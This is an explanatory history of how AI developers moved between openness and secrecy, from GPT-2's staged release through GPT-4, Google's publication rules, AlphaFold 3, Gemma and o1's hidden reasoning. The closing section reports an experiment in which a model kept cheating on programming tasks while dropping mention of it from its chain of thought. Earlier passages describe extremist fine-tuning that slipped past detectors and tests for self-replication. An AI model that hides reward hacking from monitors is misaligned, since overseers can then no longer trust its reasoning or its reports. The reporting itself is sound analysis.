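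A detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both human and machine-written posts can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If 1 percent of a million posts are machine-written, it catches 9,500 of those 10,000 but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flags are human-written. At 99.9 percent accuracy, only about one in eleven would be. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 percent accuracy. An opponent could also make detection harder by changing how the model chose its words or by fine-tuning it. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its detectors fell to 76 percent.

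To study deliberate misuse, researchers at Middlebury's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, each on the writings of one ideology: white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism or Marxism-Leninism. The material included mass shooters' manifestos and speeches by the leader of Islamic State. They generated about 50 passages from each copy, starting with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". Keyword counts and automatic sorting by topic showed that the passages mostly kept to the ideology of their source, though part of one white-supremacist passage argued against Christianity. In a small test, an existing detector missed most of the fine-tuned copies' text, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few positive results from one account would be grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that an extremist group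 could build a tool to generate text in line with its ideology, but did not test whether that text would recruit anybody.

**Observed misuse.** OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums previously used to organise disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code and no sign of large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to lack the skill to do much. Governments and sophisticated criminals are far harder to monitor, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

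Critics could say the lack of visible misuse showed that the model had never been dangerous, and OpenAI could say it showed that the delay had worked. For most of the staged release, the public had only the smaller versions, so the lack of visible misuse is little evidence of what people would have done with the full one.

### Students rebuild the model

OpenAI could delay the spread of GPT-2 only until someone else built and released an equivalent. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model.

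In April, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI started work on Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, and they published it in late May. They posted the training code and sent the largest version to researchers who asked by email, but initially kept that version from the public. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, told Shevlane that OpenAI's partnership programme had offered his group only limited use of a demonstration of a mid-sized version of GPT-2, so they had built their own model.

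In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used free computing from Google that he valued at $43,000. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, called him to explain the dangers of disinformation but did not fully persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superhuman AI safe, conceded that GPT-2 itself would do little harm but argued that laboratories needed a norm that allowed them to take their time. Leahy agreed and kept his model private. It later turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.

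On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, two master's students at Brown University posted a 1.5-billion-parameter model for anyone to download. In standard tests of predicting text, it generally scored between OpenAI's two largest versions. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience of language modelling, had adapted Grover's code, and had used about $50,000 worth of computing. The whole project, including failed attempts, used about $500,000 of free computing from Google, but one of the students told Shevlane that a patient person could have trained a model for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users specify the style and subject of the text.

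Google had a commercial reason to help. Engineers have to adapt training code to each kind of chip, so a well-known model that ran on Google's chips would attract customers to them. Its rival Nvidia published code for training even larger models on its own chips but kept the weights private. The suppliers' interest in selling hardware therefore worked against OpenAI's attempt to slow the technology's spread.

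Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a comparable model out of a malicious user's reach for four to seven months, and calls it a partial success. Cameron admitted that the growing number of similar models contributed to the decision to release the last version. OpenAI had withheld the weights but published a paper describing the method, and Leahy thought the code it released was about 80 percent of what he needed. Most of the remaining barrier was the cost of computing, which a sponsor could cover at once and which falls over time anyway. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, by then the author of a public project for training small models, reported matching GPT-2's performance for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019, according to Willison (2026). Karpathy estimated that the cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 million to train would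 cost about $26,000 four years later, so withholding weights alone can give people time to prepare but can't provide lasting control.

### The dispute over the decision

Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers reacted mostly with hostility. Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, called the decision "a win-win-win for OpenAI", because the company had done good work, made it look more important by hiding it, and got to talk about saving the world. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. Press coverage about AI research that was "too dangerous to release", a phrase quoted in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, added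 to the irritation, as did some journalists' being able to try the model before other scientists.

The complaint that GPT-2 was nothing special had some basis. On one standard test of predicting Wikipedia text, it lowered the record only from 18.3 to 17.5 (lower is better). Its long passages of coherent writing were a bigger advance, but harder to measure. Researchers who cared about credit heard the warning about GPT-2 as a claim to have invented something new. Shevlane points out that the charge of hype was almost unavoidable, because a laboratory that warns of a new danger is also making that claim.

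A stronger, scientific objection was that outsiders cannot check claims about a model, find its faults or design defences without access to it. Zellers thought that withholding was the greatest danger, since adversaries would eventually build such models and defenders would have no answer ready. Grover's team adapted their model into a detector that recognised Grover's own output with 92 percent accuracy, which partly supported his view. But this argument depends on two assumptions, that studying a model that can be misused reveals a defence and that websites would pay to run every post through a detector. It also justifies giving the model to researchers, but not necessarily to everyone. On this view, OpenAI's mistake was to give access to so few researchers.

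Defenders of the decision often granted that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. They wanted researchers to get used to considering harm before publication while mistakes would still do little harm. Cameron said that if OpenAI didn't start changing publication norms while doing so still looked like "a big joke", the field would not be ready in five years, when it would matter. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* made the related argument that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people would misuse the models they released.

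Rehearsing early risks a false alarm, which can discredit the next warning. Clark, who later left for the AI company Anthropic, reflected on the decision in 2024, in passages quoted by Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*. He compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still lose by misjudging when. He thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy.

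### How researchers divided, and what became of the norm

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full model. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least some of the questions. Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it, though only 20 percent agreed strongly. Eighty-four percent said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while 22 percent said they must always share the trained model.

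These answers suggest that OpenAI's loudest critics were not typical, since few researchers thought that withholding a model was always wrong. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. But the results don't show that respondents approved of what OpenAI did, because Zhang and colleagues reported opinions about sharing in general rather than about GPT-2. Most respondents also thought that researchers should be encouraged to share models, even if they need not always do so, and someone can support a review while expecting it to end in publication.

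In practice, companies were more cautious than university researchers. Hugging Face, then a small company making conversational software, said in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's timetable, though it said that people exaggerated the danger of fake news. Google, Microsoft and Facebook each held back models in 2019 and early 2020, citing risk in some cases and saying little in others. A university group released the first full-sized copy. Shevlane attributes the difference to companies having managers who can block a release, as well as lawyers and press officers who worry about one. Cameron said that Nvidia withheld its weights to avoid bad publicity, so some of this restraint came from concern about reputation rather than harm.

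OpenAI also tried to make the practice more widespread. In March 2019 it and the Partnership on AI, a body whose members include technology companies and non-profits, held a dinner at which researchers and managers discussed whether company reviews should cover malicious use, but they did not agree. The two organisations began a joint project on publication norms in June. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required authors to describe the social impact of their work and rejected four papers on ethical grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access to models. In OpenAI's partnerships the developer chose, so auditors might fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. Developers restricted models on security grounds in 2026, but nobody can say how much GPT-2's example influenced them.

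### The commercial explanation

In March 2019, a month after withholding GPT-2, OpenAI announced that it would become a "capped-profit" company, a hybrid of non-profit and business that can take investors' money but limits what they earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. A suspicious reader could think OpenAI had advertised its technology as too powerful to share when it was about to raise money. Leahy at first assumed OpenAI was hoarding the model out of corporate greed.

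OpenAI does not seem to have meant to sell GPT-2. It launched no product based on the model, let its partners use the larger versions without charge, and gave the full version away less than four months after Microsoft's investment. The licence in its public code repository allowed anyone to sell copies. The exclusive licence that came with Microsoft's investment evidently did not prevent a release on these terms.

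Publicity is a more plausible commercial motive. Attention helps a company raise money and hire, and OpenAI ended both its February and November posts by inviting readers to apply for jobs. The free release of the full model is weak evidence against this motive, because by then OpenAI had already benefited from the attention and, with OpenGPT-2 and CTRL available, had little left to protect. But neither the timing nor the publicity proves a commercial motive. The staff Shevlane interviewed traced their concern to 2018, before the new company existed, although OpenAI's leaders had been planning to raise commercial money since 2017.

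OpenAI's conduct fits the safety explanation fairly well. It relaxed the restriction in steps, as tests and monitoring turned up little danger and copies of the model reduced the added risk of releasing it. But those copies also ended OpenAI's lead, so the timing fits the competition explanation too. The strongest evidence for the safety explanation is that the decision angered the researchers OpenAI had once courted by promising openness. Cameron said that the staff had expected this: "we weren't naive about how badly this would pan out".

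## OpenAI's move to paid access and undisclosed methods, 2020 to 2023

On 11 June 2020, seven months after publishing the full GPT-2, OpenAI opened an API through which approved customers could send text to GPT-3 and receive the model's continuation. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and OpenAI released no version of its weights, as it had for GPT-2. OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020. In March 2023 it launched GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or training methods.

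### Three reasons for selling access

The API was OpenAI's first commercial product. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that it began as a free two-month trial for invited users. Before a customer could launch an application, OpenAI reviewed it, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer would deal with misuse. In its launch post, which it updated that September, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing the models:

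- Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large that few organisations except big companies could run them, and an API would let smaller ones benefit too.
- OpenAI could cut off abusive customers and widen access gradually, which is impossible once the weights are public.

The revenue reason is credible. OpenAI's leaders had concluded in 2017 that donations would not pay for the computing they needed, and a laboratory founded as a charity had little reason to claim a commercial motive it didn't have. The need for revenue also explains why OpenAI withheld the weights, since cloud companies could have used them to compete with it. The API's early revenue is unknown, but demand grew quickly. By March 2021, developers had built GPT-3 into more than 300 applications, according to VentureBeat.

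OpenAI's argument about model size is weaker. At two bytes per parameter, the largest GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, far more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold. Few small businesses could have run it, so the API did widen access. But OpenAI could have published the weights as well without making those customers worse off. The argument also doesn't apply to the smaller models. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, four of them smaller than the full GPT-2, which it had already released. It kept the weights of all eight private and sold access to two of those four. When OpenAI (2024) restated its 2020 reasons for a US government inquiry into open weights, it quoted the passages on revenue and misuse but left out the one on size.

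The misuse reason describes a real difference between an API and a download, because a developer can cut off a user's access to an API but not to downloaded weights. The best evidence that this control works is OpenAI's own account of later models. In the same 2024 statement, it said that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers had held the weights, they could have continued on their own machines. Like the size reason, though, the misuse reason does not easily explain withholding the smallest versions of GPT-3. Anyone could already download GPT-2, so releasing these small versions would have added little risk, even if training on more data had made them somewhat better at producing text.

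Controlling access through an API let OpenAI both earn money and limit misuse, so its choice of an API doesn't show which aim mattered more. OpenAI's treatment of the small models suggests that safety alone doesn't explain the policy.

### Microsoft's licence and the end of the waiting list

On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3". OpenAI (2020) published a notice the same day that did not use the word "exclusive" and told API customers that nothing would change for them. The companies did not disclose the price. Asked what the licence covered, a Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that it gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model" (*Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI’s Astonishing GPT-3 Model*). Other companies could send text to GPT-3 through the API, but only Microsoft could build the model itself into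 its products.

Kevin Scott, whose sceptical email about OpenAI later became public in Musk's lawsuit, wrote Microsoft's announcement. He described the deal as part of an effort that "democratizes AI technology", meaning that many people could use it.

The licence came three months after the API, so it cannot by itself explain the decision in June. But Microsoft's 2019 investment had already entitled it to an exclusive licence for one of OpenAI's models, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to keep GPT-3 closed from the start. The exclusivity is also hard to justify on safety grounds, because a cautious developer might share its code with one trustworthy company but would have no safety reason to promise to refuse others. The exclusivity protected Microsoft from competitors such as Amazon.

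OpenAI dropped the API's waiting list in November 2021. It credited better safeguards, including a free filter for harmful content and models that followed instructions more reliably (OpenAI, 2021). It continued to review applications before launch and banned content such as political campaigning and spam. Developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still could not sign up, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

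OpenAI relaxed its restrictions as its defences improved, which fits the safety explanation. A company that wanted more customers would have done the same, but it might also have dropped the reviews, because they slowed customers down. OpenAI relaxed only the rules on who could use its service, and did not release GPT-3's weights even after others had published a model of the same size.

### What outsiders could rebuild

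OpenAI had still told other researchers a great deal about GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which came out two weeks before the API, listed the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate for each of the eight versions. It reported that every version was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and gave the sources of the text and the share of each. But it was vague about two collections that made up 16 percent of the training mix, which it called "Books1" and "Books2" and described only as books from the internet.

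A rival can estimate the cost of training a model from its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The largest GPT-3 model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³, operations. The rival can then use the price of computing to convert that number into a budget.

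Connor Leahy, the student who had rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019 and agreed to keep his copy private, founded EleutherAI in July 2020 with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as an online chat group whose members wanted to replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. Stella Biderman, a leading member, later told the US Senate that the founders thought OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 had stifled research on the model's limitations and biases.

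Because OpenAI had withheld its training code and data, EleutherAI wrote its own code and assembled the Pile, an 835-gigabyte collection of 22 datasets. It took many of the settings from OpenAI's paper because it could not afford the experiments needed to find its own. VentureBeat reported in January 2021 that CoreWeave, a cloud company, was lending the group hardware for free in return for an open model that CoreWeave's customers could use. Biderman told members that the company was excited about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly", according to a message reprinted in EleutherAI's history of its first year. Google had earlier helped people copy GPT-2 for a similar commercial reason.

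EleutherAI released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in June 2021. It performed about as well as the GPT-3 version closest to it in size and as Curie, a model OpenAI sold through its API. A year after OpenAI had cited its models' size as a reason not to publish them, people could run a free equivalent of one of its paid products on a single good graphics card. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in early 2022, with 20 billion parameters. EleutherAI never reached GPT-3's 175 billion, partly because of a worldwide shortage of graphics processors.

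In a blog post that InfoQ (2021) attributed to Leahy, EleutherAI defended its plan to release a large model. It argued that safety researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, and that GPT-3 had been in use long enough to show that models of its size would not cause a catastrophe. It also blamed more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 on the paper, which had revealed that a simple method worked if a developer spent enough. It said that companies came close to "security theatre" when they put a model behind a paid API and called this a contribution to safety. However, EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a system might do. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) concedes that the release might speed up work on more capable models, but argues that the benefits outweigh this risk.

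The figure of 99 percent was a guess, and later events only partly support it. The public could not download a model of GPT-3's size until July 2022, more than two years after the paper and a much longer delay than OpenAI had achieved with GPT-2. But the delay mainly affected people without money. By mid-2021 EleutherAI could point to very large models from Google, Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea. Withholding the weights therefore did more to hold back students and small criminal groups than governments or large companies, and EleutherAI believed that the most capable bad actors would do nearly all the harm.

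In July 2022, BigScience, a collaboration that grew out of Hugging Face and language researchers in France, released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, *BLOOM*, 2022). The French state provided time on its Jean Zay supercomputer. More than 1,200 people registered for the project, and hundreds contributed directly. The participants objected that companies kept most large models from the public and trained them mainly on English, so they trained BLOOM on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

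BigScience also tried to limit misuse when it published BLOOM's weights, by forbidding certain uses in the licence. Such a licence can deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it does little to stop someone who uses a downloaded copy in secret.

### GPT-4 and the missing details

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) the same day. The report left out most of the kinds of information that EleutherAI had drawn on.

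| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Private | Private |
| Number of parameters | 175 billion, with seven smaller versions | Not disclosed |
| Architecture | Close to GPT-2's, with the number and width of layers | A "Transformer-style model", the standard design |
| Training data | Five sources, with the size and share of each | Public and licensed data, with no list of sources |
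| Computing used in training | Charted for each version | Not disclosed |
| Training settings | Batch sizes and learning rates | Not disclosed |

OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

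OpenAI withheld details even when it reported a scientific result. Its engineers had predicted GPT-4's final error rate on a set of computer code by fitting a curve to much smaller models, some trained with 10,000 times less computing. The chart of this result gives each model's computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the prediction was accurate but cannot work out how much computing GPT-4's training used.

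OpenAI disclosed more about risks. It published a long system card with results from outside testers and examples of harmful answers, and it explained how it had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) praises this combination of test results, safety disclosures and admitted limitations, and credits it with influencing the rest of the industry. Ben Schmidt, of the company Nomic AI, was critical and tweeted that "we can call it shut on 'Open' AI". Both reactions are consistent with OpenAI's forecast in its 2018 Charter that it would publish less overall but more about safety.

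### Sutskever's ranking of the reasons

In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, published by the technology news site The Verge the day after the launch, Vincent reported an interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever gave competition as the main reason for not disclosing GPT-4's methods. He said the model had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop, and many other companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became capable of more harm.

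This is strong evidence, because Sutskever ranked the less flattering motive higher within a day of the launch. The system card supports his ranking, since OpenAI had measured little danger in 2023 that would have called for this much secrecy. Testers found that GPT-4 could save several hours of research for someone seeking information about weapons, but that access to it was not enough to build one. It was also poor at writing working attacks on the software flaws it found. OpenAI (2024) later said that its tests of whether GPT-4 could help create biological threats had found no significant marginal risk.

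Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever replied. He predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Altman took nearly the opposite view in January 2025, saying OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). The company released its gpt-oss models that August.

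Sutskever's answer does not fit well with his email of January 2016, which proposed being open at first and closed later. The email was still private when he gave the interview. He may have decided by then that even the early openness was a mistake, but he was also describing something he had planned seven years earlier as a change of mind.

### How far the safety reason reaches

Withholding training methods is easier to defend on safety grounds than withholding the other undisclosed items. A group with enough computing power and no interest in precautions could follow a published method to build a similar model without safeguards. EleutherAI's use of GPT-3's settings shows that such details save a newcomer time and money.

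Withholding GPT-4's parameter count is harder to defend, because knowing it wouldn't help anyone write malware or get around the model's refusals. The best argument for withholding it is that disclosure could speed up a race between developers. A rival that knows a model's size and how much data its developer used can estimate the cost, persuade investors and skip some failed experiments. OpenAI warned in the system card that a race could lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. On this view, any detail that helps a competitor is dangerous, so safety is a reason to withhold everything that OpenAI withheld.

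The launch of GPT-4 was itself likely to speed up the AI race. Expert forecasters recruited by OpenAI predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly would both reduce this effect. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because it worried about racing, and this counts in its favour because Bostrom's argument depends on the leader slowing down. But it did not wait the further six months. It also expected GPT-4 to increase demand for competing products in other countries. Disclosing the parameter count would probably have sped up the race only a little compared with a public launch and a page of impressive exam scores.

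Sutskever defended keeping the training data secret by saying that "training data is technology". Choosing and filtering text takes skill, and a full list of the data would help a rival much as a list of settings would. Another possible argument is security, since an attacker who knew exactly which websites OpenAI used could plant misleading text there for the next model to learn from.

The argument for disclosure is that outsiders need to know what a model was trained on in order to check it. Schmidt told Vincent that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained without experience of snow, and that people likewise need to know what went into GPT-4 to judge where it will fail. Outsiders also need the data to verify test scores. OpenAI discovered that GPT-4's training data contained parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, and dropped that test from its results. No outsider could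 have found the error. A summary of the training data by language and type of source would have answered much of Schmidt's concern while telling an attacker very little, though it would not have exposed the BIG-bench error.

OpenAI may also have had a legal motive, which is not one of the four usual explanations. Artists and the photograph agency Getty Images were already suing companies that had trained image generators on their work. When Vincent asked whether legal liability was one reason for withholding the data, Sutskever said the reason was much the same as for withholding the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material. His silence proves nothing, but fear of lawsuits would explain secrecy about data sources better than fear of misuse does.

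Confidential disclosure could meet most of the objections on both sides. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons for secrecy were good but said that companies should not make such decisions alone, and she wanted independent bodies to examine the risks. OpenAI had taken a step in this direction by letting the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. The testers found early versions ineffective at this, but OpenAI did not let them fine-tune the model or test the version it released to the public.

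## Research papers and model documents held back, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI built all its GPT models on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 in the paper "Attention Is All You Need". By March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 without disclosing its methods, Google had also begun to restrict what its researchers could publish.

### Google's rules on research papers

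Google restricted access to its models, citing safety, before it restricted its papers. In November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" (Fortune, 2023). About four weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone for free, and in March 2023 Google opened its own chatbot, Bard. Competition explains this change more simply than safety does, since four months left little time to build better controls. Google could still argue that ChatGPT had lowered the marginal risk of Bard, because people who wanted to mass-produce text no longer needed Google's help.

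Google restricted the publication of papers for competitive reasons. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, told staff at a meeting they could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products, according to a Washington Post report based on two people who knew about the meeting. Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading Google's papers. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* described the rule a little more loosely, as giving Google the first opportunity to use the findings.

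The evidence is secondhand, but the terms of the rule support it. Publication depended on whether Google had used a finding, regardless of its danger, so even a harmless result could wait for years if it wasn't in a product, and a risky one could appear as soon as it was. Dean made the same complaint about OpenAI that Andrej Karpathy had made about Google in 2018.

In April 2023, Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traces DeepMind's tighter publication policy to the merger.

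In April 2025, the Financial Times published accounts of DeepMind's limits on publishing research from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Managers could hold back certain papers for six months, and researchers needed several approvals before publishing, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). DeepMind blocked other papers completely. ITdaily lists three kinds: papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models, comparisons that made Gemini look bad, and some studies of weaknesses in other companies' systems, which DeepMind feared would look hostile.

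An embargo on new techniques protects a technical lead, whereas blocking an unfavourable comparison protects a product's reputation and has no safety justification. Safety is also a reason to publish a rival's weakness once the rival has had time to fix it. The scientists spoke anonymously and some had left over the rules, so they may have described DeepMind at its worst. But DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, though it said it still shared a great deal of research. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

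Publication counts are consistent with this. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,527 papers on generative AI published by leading companies between 2020 and March 2025, 969 of them from Google and DeepMind combined. It found some evidence that AI research in general became less public between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. The counts do not show why, and the study cites the same Financial Times article for a motive.

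In September 2026, Google launched the DeepMind Institute to publish work on how artificial general intelligence might affect society. Its first papers cover topics including economic policy and the transparency of models' reasoning (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Google is publishing more about AI's effects while guarding its techniques, which resembles what OpenAI forecast in its 2018 Charter.

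Two months later, DeepMind employees in London protested against contracts that forbid them to disparage the company. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and one told the Washington Post that the restriction's purpose was "to basically intimidate people", according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). Google replied that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed new hires' contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The older contracts, which remained in dispute, could keep a researcher whose critical paper is blocked from describing the problem in public.

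### AlphaFold 3

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing work as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. DeepMind had already been much less willing to release the latest version of AlphaFold a year earlier.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2 in 2021 and later let companies use both. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company founded in 2021 by Google's parent, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis leads both DeepMind and Isomorphic. In January 2024, the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic $82.5 million upfront and up to almost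 $3 billion more if the research succeeded.

Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 with pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, but no working code or weights. Scientists could instead use a free website for non-commercial work, but it limited them to ten predictions a day and a short list of small molecules. They therefore could not test one of the paper's central claims, about how well the model handled new drug candidates. The website's terms also forbade distillation (training another model on its predictions).

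Ten researchers wrote to Nature in protest, and more than a thousand others signed their letter. They argued that science depends on people being able to check and build on published work, and that a limited website did not allow either. Nature's policy normally requires authors to make their code available to readers. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had asked for the code without success.

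Nature defended its exception on two grounds. Magdalena Skipper, its editor-in-chief, said the editors had considered the risk of biological misuse. In an editorial, the journal added that private companies fund most of the world's research and development and leave much of it unpublished, so it wanted to encourage them to submit work for review. Under that second argument, a journal accepts an incomplete paper because the company might otherwise publish nothing. The argument also strengthens a company's threat not to publish.

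DeepMind gave way on 13 May 2024, five days after publication, when its head of science, Pushmeet Kohli, promised to release AlphaFold 3 for academic use within six months. The company released it on 11 November. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, but only academic researchers could apply for the weights, and Google decided whom to approve.

Kohli had explained the original decision to Nature at launch, saying that DeepMind wanted scientists to benefit while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". This is unusually good evidence of a commercial motive because a senior official stated it before the protest. DeepMind also consulted more than 50 specialists about biosecurity and other risks. But its restrictions separated academic users from commercial ones, which revenue explains better than safety does, since a pharmaceutical company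 is no more likely than a university laboratory to make a weapon.

The protest forced DeepMind to make only concessions that did Isomorphic little harm. Meanwhile, others rebuilt the model from the paper, as students had rebuilt GPT-2. By September 2024, the Chinese company Baidu and the American start-up Chai Discovery had released similar models. Within days of DeepMind's release, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, which companies could use freely. DeepMind still kept its ban on commercial use. In February 2026, Isomorphic announced a more accurate successor for its own drug research and published its test results, but kept the model and most of the method private.

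### Gemma and Gemini

Google gave other models away while it was restricting papers and AlphaFold 3. In February 2024 it released the weights of Gemma, a family of small language models built with the same research as Gemini. The first two had roughly 2 billion and 7 billion parameters and were small enough to run on a good personal computer. Google DeepMind's website still lists Gemma under "Open models", apart from Gemini, which customers can use only through Google's services.

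One possible reason appears in an internal memo by a Google engineer, leaked in May 2023. He argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over the volunteers improving Meta's leaked Llama model. Meta was getting their work for free, he wrote, and Google should publish small models of its own so that outsiders would build on its technology. The memo was one engineer's opinion, and Hassabis said that summer that he disagreed with its conclusions. Still, nine months after the leak, Google did much of what the engineer had proposed, though it did not release the larger models that he thought would lose their value.

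Google's decision to open only its smaller, less capable models fits the rule that companies keep models closed in markets they lead and open them where they trail. Google had a valuable product to protect in paid services, but among developers who wanted downloadable weights, it was behind Meta and had few sales to lose. Safety could also explain the decision, so it does not establish Google's motive on its own.

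Google gradually made Gemma more open. The original licence listed forbidden uses and required developers to pass the list on with any modified version, so it failed White and colleagues' openness test. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, but still kept the training data private.

In autumn 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma model had generated a false allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

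### Hidden reasoning

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview, which it had trained to work through a problem in writing, in a "chain of thought", before answering. OpenAI charged customers for the chain of thought but showed them only a summary written by a model.

In its launch post, OpenAI named user experience, "competitive advantage" and the monitoring of models as considerations. The monitoring argument runs as follows:

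1. If a model plans something harmful, it may write the plan in its chain of thought, where staff or another program can find it.
2. Training the model to keep that text polite and acceptable could teach it to leave the plan out.
3. OpenAI therefore wanted to leave the text alone, but did not want customers to read whatever the model wrote.

OpenAI later published an experiment that supports the second step. When its researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating on programming tasks, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. This is a good reason not to train models to tidy their reasoning, but a weaker reason to hide that reasoning from everyone, because OpenAI could have shown it to approved researchers, who would not have mistaken it for a finished answer.

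The competitive reason for withholding chains of thought is that they are valuable for distillation, because they show how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said in January 2025 that showing the full chain of thought would lead to "competitive distillation". Days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a reasoning model that showed its full reasoning. The following week, OpenAI began to show longer summaries, but not the original text.

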